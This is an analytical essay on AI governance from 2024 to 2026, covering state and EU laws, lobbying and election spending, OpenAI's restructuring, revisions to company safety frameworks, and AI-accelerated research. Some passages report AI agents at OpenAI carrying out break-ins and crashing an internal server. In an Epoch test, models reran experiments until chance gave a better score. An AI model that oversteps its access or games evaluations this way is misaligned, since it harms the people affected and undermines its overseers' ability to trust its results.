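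Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed that advice, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents but doesn't prohibit any releases.

New York went through a similar process in six months. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but it kept the three-day deadline for reporting incidents and added a state office to oversee developers.

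### Pre-emption in Washington and delay in Brussels

Opponents of state AI laws can fight each bill or ask Congress to override the states altogether (pre-emption). Pre-emption would change who may write the rules, so it belongs at number 4 on Meadows' list of leverage points.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. By November Republicans were promoting similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them.

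An executive order can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal move since then. A court case over Colorado's AI law is testing how much power the federal government has over state AI laws.

The most serious attempt at a bargain was a 269-page draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and in return required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*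 (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The European Union had already passed its law, so companies there asked for more time. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November, mainly on the grounds that the technical standards for complying with the law weren't ready. The EU adopted the delay in July 2026.

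| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed and amended, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Federal pre-emption | No act of Congress; the executive order stands, but opponents are contesting it |
| EU high-risk duties | Delayed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

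### The case for one rulebook and the case against it

Opponents of state AI laws argue that small companies would struggle to follow fifty different rulebooks. If complying with each state's law cost a company $20,000 a year, complying with all fifty would cost $1 million, which is half the revenue of a startup that takes in $2 million but negligible for Google. Opponents also say that slowing American companies would help China. According to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), this is the main reason the industry's donors give for their spending.

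The argument about small companies is strong against laws like Colorado's, which covers businesses that use AI as well as those that build it, but weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York also avoided much of the conflict between state rules by copying California. A developer has to meet two reporting deadlines but can largely write one safety framework for both states.

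Supporters of state laws think the companies want to avoid correction. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that large donations drown out the public's views, so that an industry gets the policies it paid for. Meadows had the same complaint about the trade regime that prompted her list. She would also have disliked a freeze on state laws because she thought systems adapt by trying many things at once, and fifty legislatures can try more than one Congress can. But the industry finds that variety costly. A federal standard as strict as the best state law would address most of the reasons both sides give. The Obernolte–Trahan draft was an attempt at one, and it failed partly because few people trusted that the federal standard would be strong enough.

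### Lobbyists and election committees

The consumer group Public Citizen counted the federal lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in a year. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, give these totals:

| Year | Lobbyists | Change | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | +66% | 17% |
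| 2024 | 3,101 | +40% | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | +15% | 26% |

Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hiring of AI lobbyists in 2025, counting a lobbyist once for each client. The figures overstate the campaign against AI rules, because some clients want more regulation and a hospital chain's lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts as much as one who worked only on AI. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic each set a new high in the first quarter of 2026.

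Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. By April 2026 it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

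The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. They also spent money on state races, including more than $1.2 million by a Meta-backed committee on Texas state primaries (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

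### How their candidates did

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not defeat that position by defeating Bores. Sledge calculated that the two networks spent about two fifths of their total primary spending on this race.

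The general election in November went badly for Republicans, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, listed the closest races, which include these:

| Race | Candidate backed | What the backers want | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Light regulation, more data centres | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
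| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Light regulation | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Light regulation | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Stronger safeguards | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Stronger safeguards | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Party affiliation explains these results better than AI policy does. Three of the four Republicans lost, whichever network backed them. In Florida, where the networks backed opposing candidates, the Democrat, backed by the light-regulation network, won.

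White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI committees had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the committees' money came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose largest single loss was in Ohio's Senate race, so this often-repeated count doesn't show how voters judged AI.

Wins in safe seats are not evidence of influence either. White's later piece, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), shows how the cryptocurrency committee Fairshake could claim a 92% success rate. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Donations to likely winners can still buy goodwill, which may be what Leading the Future wanted when it put most of its general-election money into safe seats.

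### Compensating feedback or ordinary politics

If the campaigns against AI laws are compensating feedback, the industry should push harder the further rules move from what it wants, and ease off once the rules loosen. This claim is narrower than saying that companies oppose rules that cost them money, which anyone could predict without system dynamics.

The lobbying figures don't fit policy resistance well. The largest jump came in 2023, when the United States had hardly any binding AI rules but ChatGPT had just made AI a large business. Growth slowed in 2025, the year California and New York passed their laws. The veto of SB 1047 in 2024 should have relieved some of the pressure, yet the number of lobbyists rose the next year. A growing industry with more to discuss in Washington would explain the figures at least as well. The comparison is imperfect because the figures count federal lobbyists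 and most of the rules came from states.

Leading the Future is a better example of policy resistance. It appeared two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and a month after the Senate rejected pre-emption. In October 2025, organisers of its sister nonprofit were preparing to target politicians who wanted to regulate AI at state level, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The network then spent more trying to defeat a co-author of the RAISE Act than it spent on any other race. These donors were reacting to particular laws, which would meet the first condition for policy resistance.

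But it spent the $8.1 million after New York had already removed the Act's ban and cut its fines by 90%. A feedback loop that worked like a thermostat would have weakened by then. The donors may have wanted to warn legislators in other states, in which case the punishment only had to be visible. Or the reaction may have outlasted its cause, like the factories in the 200-unit model that kept running after the policy that prompted them had ended, because the money already raised was a stock that could still be spent.

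Comparing states would give better evidence. If the reaction is a balancing loop, spending should rise most in states with the strictest bills, fall after a bill fails, and come mainly from companies the bill covers. If it is ordinary politics, spending should follow the election calendar and the industry's profits, and be about the same in states with strict bills as in states with none. State lobbying records and campaign filings contain most of the necessary data, and developers just under the $500 million revenue threshold are a natural comparison group for those just above it.

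If companies oppose a bill in proportion to its strictness, a legislator gains from starting with a modest one, as Wiener did the second time. If they spend what they can afford regardless, a modest bill attracts the same opposition as a strict one and achieves less.

### How the campaigns raised support for rules

The money also provoked a backlash. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements on what it calls tech accountability in 136 federal and governors' races. Some of them attacked candidates for accepting help from AI super PACs. By the project's count, Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024.

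This would be a reinforcing loop, in which the industry spends to stop rules, opponents cite the spending as a reason for rules, and the industry then has more to fear and spends again. The evidence is suggestive. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, included "surveillance" and "kids online" in its search terms, so many of the advertisements may have had little to do with AI laws. Candidates also linked data centres to rising household bills, which gave them another reason to run the advertisements. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on election day (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but people who oppose a data centre near their home may have no opinion about safety audits.

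Leading the Future seems to have noticed the loop and pulled back. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, which the campaign finance specialists it interviewed attributed to the public's dislike of AI. In late October Leading the Future still had $34 million unspent. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. A balancing loop would normally push harder as the threat of regulation grew, so the retreat is further evidence that public opinion limits how strong this one can get.

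Incidents probably helped the supporters of rules too. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI development after the break-ins of July and August 2026, but did not expect a quick result. Anger about data centres was also growing in those months, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the break-ins.

### What the weakened laws kept

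The final laws can be compared with the bills that came before them to get a rough offset. This table compares SB 53 with SB 1047 as the legislature passed it:

| SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Kept |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Kept |
| Plans for a public computing cluster | Kept |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Weakened to 15 days in most cases |
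| Fines of up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Weakened to at most $1 million per violation |
| Yearly independent audit | Dropped |
| Ability to shut the model down | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Dropped |
| Identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | Dropped |

If a weakened provision counts as half, SB 53 kept 4 of 9 provisions, an offset of 56%. Counting weakened provisions as fully kept gives 44%, and counting them as lost gives 67%. The offset also depends on which version of SB 1047 is the starting point. The first draft would also have created a state agency to oversee frontier models, which legislators removed in August 2024 to answer critics. Counting the agency as a tenth provision raises the 56% figure to 60%.

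All of these figures give every provision equal weight, though some were surely more useful than others. The four that SB 53 dropped are the ones that could have forced a company to change or withhold a model. The offset would be much higher if those four would have prevented most of the harm, and lower if companies would have complied with them only on paper. SB 53 also requires companies to send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally, which SB 1047 did not. Not every cut can be attributed to lobbying, since some academics opposed SB 1047 and Newsom had objections of his own.

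The pattern of the cuts partly supports Meadows. In both California and New York, legislators kept the information flows in some form but dropped most of the rules about what a company may do. The compute threshold, a parameter, stayed at 10^26. But fines are parameters too, and legislators in both states cut them by about 90%. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. A parameter that sets the penalty for breaking a rule can therefore meet as much resistance as the rule itself.

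Pre-emption, the only proposal at number 4, met the most resistance if measured by the Senate's 99 votes against it. But here the industry's allies wanted to change the system and the states defended it. Meadows' prediction that systems resist change more at higher leverage points seems to hold whichever side wants the change.

The European delay needs a different calculation because the EU kept the high-risk duties and only postponed their start. For hiring and credit scoring, the delay is 16 months, an offset of about 27% over the five years from August 2026. The true loss is smaller if companies couldn't have complied without the missing standards, and it will be larger if the EU delays the duties again.

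No federal law has yet overridden a state AI law, so pre-emption has not offset any of the state laws' effects. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but think the new Congress could pass a national standard. Such a standard could offset the state laws' effects or add to them. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, but also revived the independent scrutiny of the largest developers that California had sought in SB 1047 and then given up.

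## Company missions and safety pledges under competition

Some AI companies tried to bind themselves before any legislature did. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity, and Anthropic promised not to train models it couldn't make safe. If such commitments describe a company's actual purpose, they act on its goal, which is number 3 on Meadows' list, two places above rules such as laws. But Meadows judged a system's goal by its behaviour rather than its statements, so the useful evidence is what the companies did when a commitment became expensive.

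### OpenAI's board and the people it depended on

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI found it hard to raise capital or pay its staff in equity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. One who put in $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, so the cap mattered only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. Microsoft invested $1 billion within months and had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

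On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this and needed nobody's consent. But it depended on other people to keep the company running, and they reacted at once:

| Who reacted | What they did | What they stood to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft | Their colleagues and jobs, and shares they were about to sell at a valuation of about $86 billion |
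| Investors | Pressed the board to bring Altman back | The value of their stakes |
| Microsoft | Offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him | Its access to the models behind its products |

Altman was back within five days of his dismissal. This meets all three conditions for policy resistance: people changed their behaviour because of the decision, Altman would otherwise have stayed out, and the offset was 100%. One could even call it a backfire, because three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

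The episode is weaker evidence that profit defeated the mission. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or finances. Many staff also thought they were defending the mission, and complained in their letter that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The episode does show that a board with full control of the rules can still lose if the staff and computing power it relies on can leave.

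### What the 2025 restructuring kept

Later investors made their funding conditional on OpenAI restructuring. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years, and the Japanese investor SoftBank could sharply cut its 2025 investment if OpenAI didn't do so by the end of that year. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself.

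The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's recapitalization. Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI gave up its original plan, which would have removed the nonprofit from oversight, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both states accepted a revised version in October 2025.

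| Feature | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Agreement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the for-profit | Nonprofit | Its own board | Nonprofit appoints its board |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Directors' duty | Mission first | Balance the mission with shareholders' interests | Mission only for safety and security, a balance otherwise |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | Shares | About 26% of the shares |

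According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit holds Class N shares that give it the sole power to appoint the for-profit's directors. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the for-profit's board. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the nonprofit would keep control of the board even if it sold its whole 26% stake.

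Investors got rid of the cap, and Microsoft also benefited. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025).

The weak point is that the nonprofit's board can give up the Class N shares after giving California 21 days' notice. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the for-profit's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which critics of the restructuring published. The exceptions are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom OpenAI appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who isn't on both boards.

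When the states announced the agreement, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the for-profit. That overlooks the dismissal of Altman, when the board at least tried to overrule the company. Kolter's court testimony, quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, is better evidence against Weissman's claim. Kolter said his committee had formally asked twice for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. The coalition also found no public sign that the committee, made up of part-time directors, has any staff of its own, and nobody has published how long the delays were or why the committee wanted them.

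Meadows would also have looked at the money. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.02% of the value of its holdings at the end of that year. The comparison is a little unfair because the restructuring was only two months old by then. In March 2026 the foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That is about 0.5% of its current value of roughly $200 billion, compared with the 5% a private foundation would have to spend.

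### What the courts have decided

Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit form, and a judge let the claim go to trial in 2026. Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk wanted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, removed and the for-profit dismantled, and that a win could have required OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. In May an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The judge adopted the finding and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal.

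The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI broke a promise. The case also shows that a competitor can have a reason to enforce a company's mission. Musk had started a rival AI company in 2023, and Altman accused him of suing to hold OpenAI back.

State officials have done more to enforce the mission than anyone else. The founders chose to make OpenAI a charity in 2015 for other reasons, but that choice gave two attorneys general a say in the 2025 restructuring. The goal (number 3 on Meadows' list) survived largely because of a rule (number 5). California's lawsuit of November 2026, over the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance instead of the restructuring agreement. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal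 policies and repeatedly put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do as its models become more dangerous. It works as a balancing loop, in which the company measures a danger, compares it with a limit and responds if the limit is near. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original loop had four steps:

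1. Anthropic named a dangerous capability, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon.
2. It tested its models for that capability at regular intervals.
3. If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level.
4. If the safeguards weren't ready, it could not train or release the model.

The loop produced at least one clear result. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third safety level, which includes stronger protection against model theft and classifiers that block content related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had developed better classifiers to meet the standard and that the costs had been reasonable.

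Measuring the danger was harder. Anthropic's models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Meadows would have recognised this as a feedback delay that was too long relative to how fast the models were changing.

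### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and most of the revisions were small. These are the ones that changed the loop most:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between full rounds of testing instead of three; a broader argument about risk instead of fixed tests; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one |
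| 2.2, May 2025 | No need to protect models at the third safety level against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more unconditional promise to halt; regular public risk reports and safety goals instead |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A narrower definition of when AI has sped up AI research enough to cross the threshold |

Meadows described a trap called drift to low performance, in which people let a standard slip towards what they are achieving. Some of the revisions look like this. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and the next version of its policy doubled the three-month interval between tests. Anthropic argued that the shorter deadline had led to hurried testing. It also removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered, in the month it first had to meet that standard. It argued that the weapons risks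 in question came mainly from ordinary users getting past the safeguards, not from theft by staff. Both arguments are plausible, but a series of plausible arguments can still lower a standard a long way.

Some of the revisions added oversight. Version 3 introduced risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose its directors, can now request such a review. Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reported meeting one of them nearly three months early by building an automated system to find ways around the company's safeguards, though Anthropic itself chose the goal and judged whether it had been met.

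Under the definition Anthropic revised in July 2026, its threshold for AI research is a doubling of the overall pace of progress, roughly two years of past progress in one. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to the old pace, AI would have doubled the speed of research. The model still wouldn't cross the threshold, because overall progress hadn't accelerated.

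### Why it dropped the promise to halt

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This was the policy's central commitment until 2026, when Version 3 replaced it with plans that Anthropic will follow whatever others do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone.

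Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do together. If one stopped to add safeguards while the rest went ahead, the most careless companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that no company could reach the highest security levels without government help. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

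Two conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed those safeguards, and delay if it can't. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has an equally capable model and weak safeguards, though Anthropic could still choose to halt.

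Critics saw this as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz lists the commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among those Anthropic abandoned. GovAI, a British research institute, was more sympathetic. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its researchers argued that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

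### What other companies allow themselves

Some frameworks already gave companies that excuse. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta assesses whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a competitor's release of an equally capable model could make Meta's own look less risky. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them.

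Clauses like these connect the companies' loops to one another. Suppose four developers have safeguards at levels 5, 4, 4 and 2. If each relaxes to match the weakest, all end up at 2, though a company with a clause like OpenAI's would stop somewhat above that. If each tries to match the strongest, all end up at 5. One of Meadows' remedies for drift was to set standards by the best performance instead of the worst, which is essentially the strategy Anthropic's chief executive calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

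There is some evidence for both directions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies copied its use of classifiers against biological weapons. But OpenAI published a second, weaker framework in May 2026, three months after Anthropic's rewrite. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's rewrite caused this, and the law is a more likely cause.

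According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI wrote the weaker document specifically to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. The document omits a promise, still in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less in the document they use to comply. This is probably policy resistance, although the size of the effect depends on whether companies would have kept the voluntary promises anyway.

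### Competition as the real goal

The argument that competition is the real goal rests on what companies did when a commitment conflicted with staying competitive. OpenAI removed its profit cap once investors demanded it. Anthropic dropped its promise to halt while its competitors were close behind, and gave competition as a reason. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July 2026, three days after its agents had crashed an internal server.

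But companies also made decisions that cost them time or money:

| Decision | Cost to the company | Main source of the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates its third safety level, 2025 | "Reasonable", by its own account | Its own framework |
| OpenAI keeps the nonprofit in control, 2025 | Less power for investors | Two attorneys general |
| OpenAI delays models at its safety committee's request | Unknown | The nonprofit |
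| OpenAI pauses some work on its Astra model, August 2026 | About three weeks for its largest training run | Its own framework, soon after the break-ins |
| Anthropic postpones training its next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Its executives; no rule required it |

The Astra pause shows that a framework can flag a risk before a company has defined the safeguards for it. In August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI had never defined the safeguards for a model at that level, so it had to work them out during the pause. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute the company needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI restarted its largest training run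 on August 28, before it had updated the framework, and has since released Astra.

In each of these cases the company changed the timing or conditions of its work but did not abandon a model. Safety here seems to play much the same role that profit does for Meadows, as a condition that the companies take seriously while they pursue a place at the frontier. The structures have therefore made a difference, but more as balancing loops (number 8) and rules than as goals.

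Amodei would disagree, as he argues that Anthropic's growth serves its mission because the company has to be near the front to raise other companies' standards. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company which races to raise standards also makes everyone else race. Anthropic's behaviour so far fits both accounts, because leading for the sake of safety and leading for its own sake usually require the same decisions. The two motives would require different decisions if Anthropic gained a clear lead, because its policy would then oblige it to delay until it could show that the risk was contained.

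The reactions of staff and investors also vary more than the 2023 revolt at OpenAI suggests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before it delayed the model, some because they thought the company was pushing the industry towards AI that improves itself. Anthropic is moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Its newly listed shares rose by roughly 7% after it announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have punished the company for its caution.

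The same announcement allows a rough estimate of how much competition weakens a safety precaution. Amodei proposed that every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself. If he thinks safety requires the longer wait, acting alone has shortened it by 77% to 84%. Some of that gap may reflect the caution of a first trial, and the company could lengthen the wait later.

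## Proposals to slow AI development

Proposals to slow AI development follow Meadows' advice to slow growth before strengthening the controls on it. The waiting period Amodei proposed, for example, would act on a reinforcing loop in which an AI company uses its best model to build the next one. These proposals require more cooperation than any other AI policy, since the whole industry and at least two rival governments would have to hold back together.

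### How AI speeds up AI research

AI companies hand much of their research work to agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer. Agents write code, monitor training runs and fix faults, which lets researchers test more ideas. Some of those ideas improve the next model, which then works better as an agent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. Anthropic estimates how much of its research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports both sets of figures:

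| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

Part of the rise at OpenAI may come from researchers learning which tasks to give agents. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind Anthropic's figure. Results also vary a lot by task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves finished models.

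*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could do a whole research project. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and asked them to invent a training method. It compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable's didn't help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable described this in its own notes as fishing. Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training did better but still fell short of the human method.

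*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

However, agents can speed up research without being able to do all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR had unusual access to the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for AI research.

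Claude's 26% share can't explain a speed-up of that size by itself. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Either Claude also helps a great deal with work that people lead, or its share had grown by October, or other things such as extra compute contributed more than METR thinks.

### Slower growth against faster rules

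The METR study *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) measures capability by the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. It found that this length doubles every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that public models have reached 27 hours.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a one-year rule-making spans 3.3 doublings (12 / 3.6), or about tenfold growth. The table compares this with two slower rates. The middle row shows the rate if the whole industry had the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic and then lost all of it.

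| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Task length after one year, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks |
| 6.8 months, without the speed-up | 3.4 times | 92 hours |
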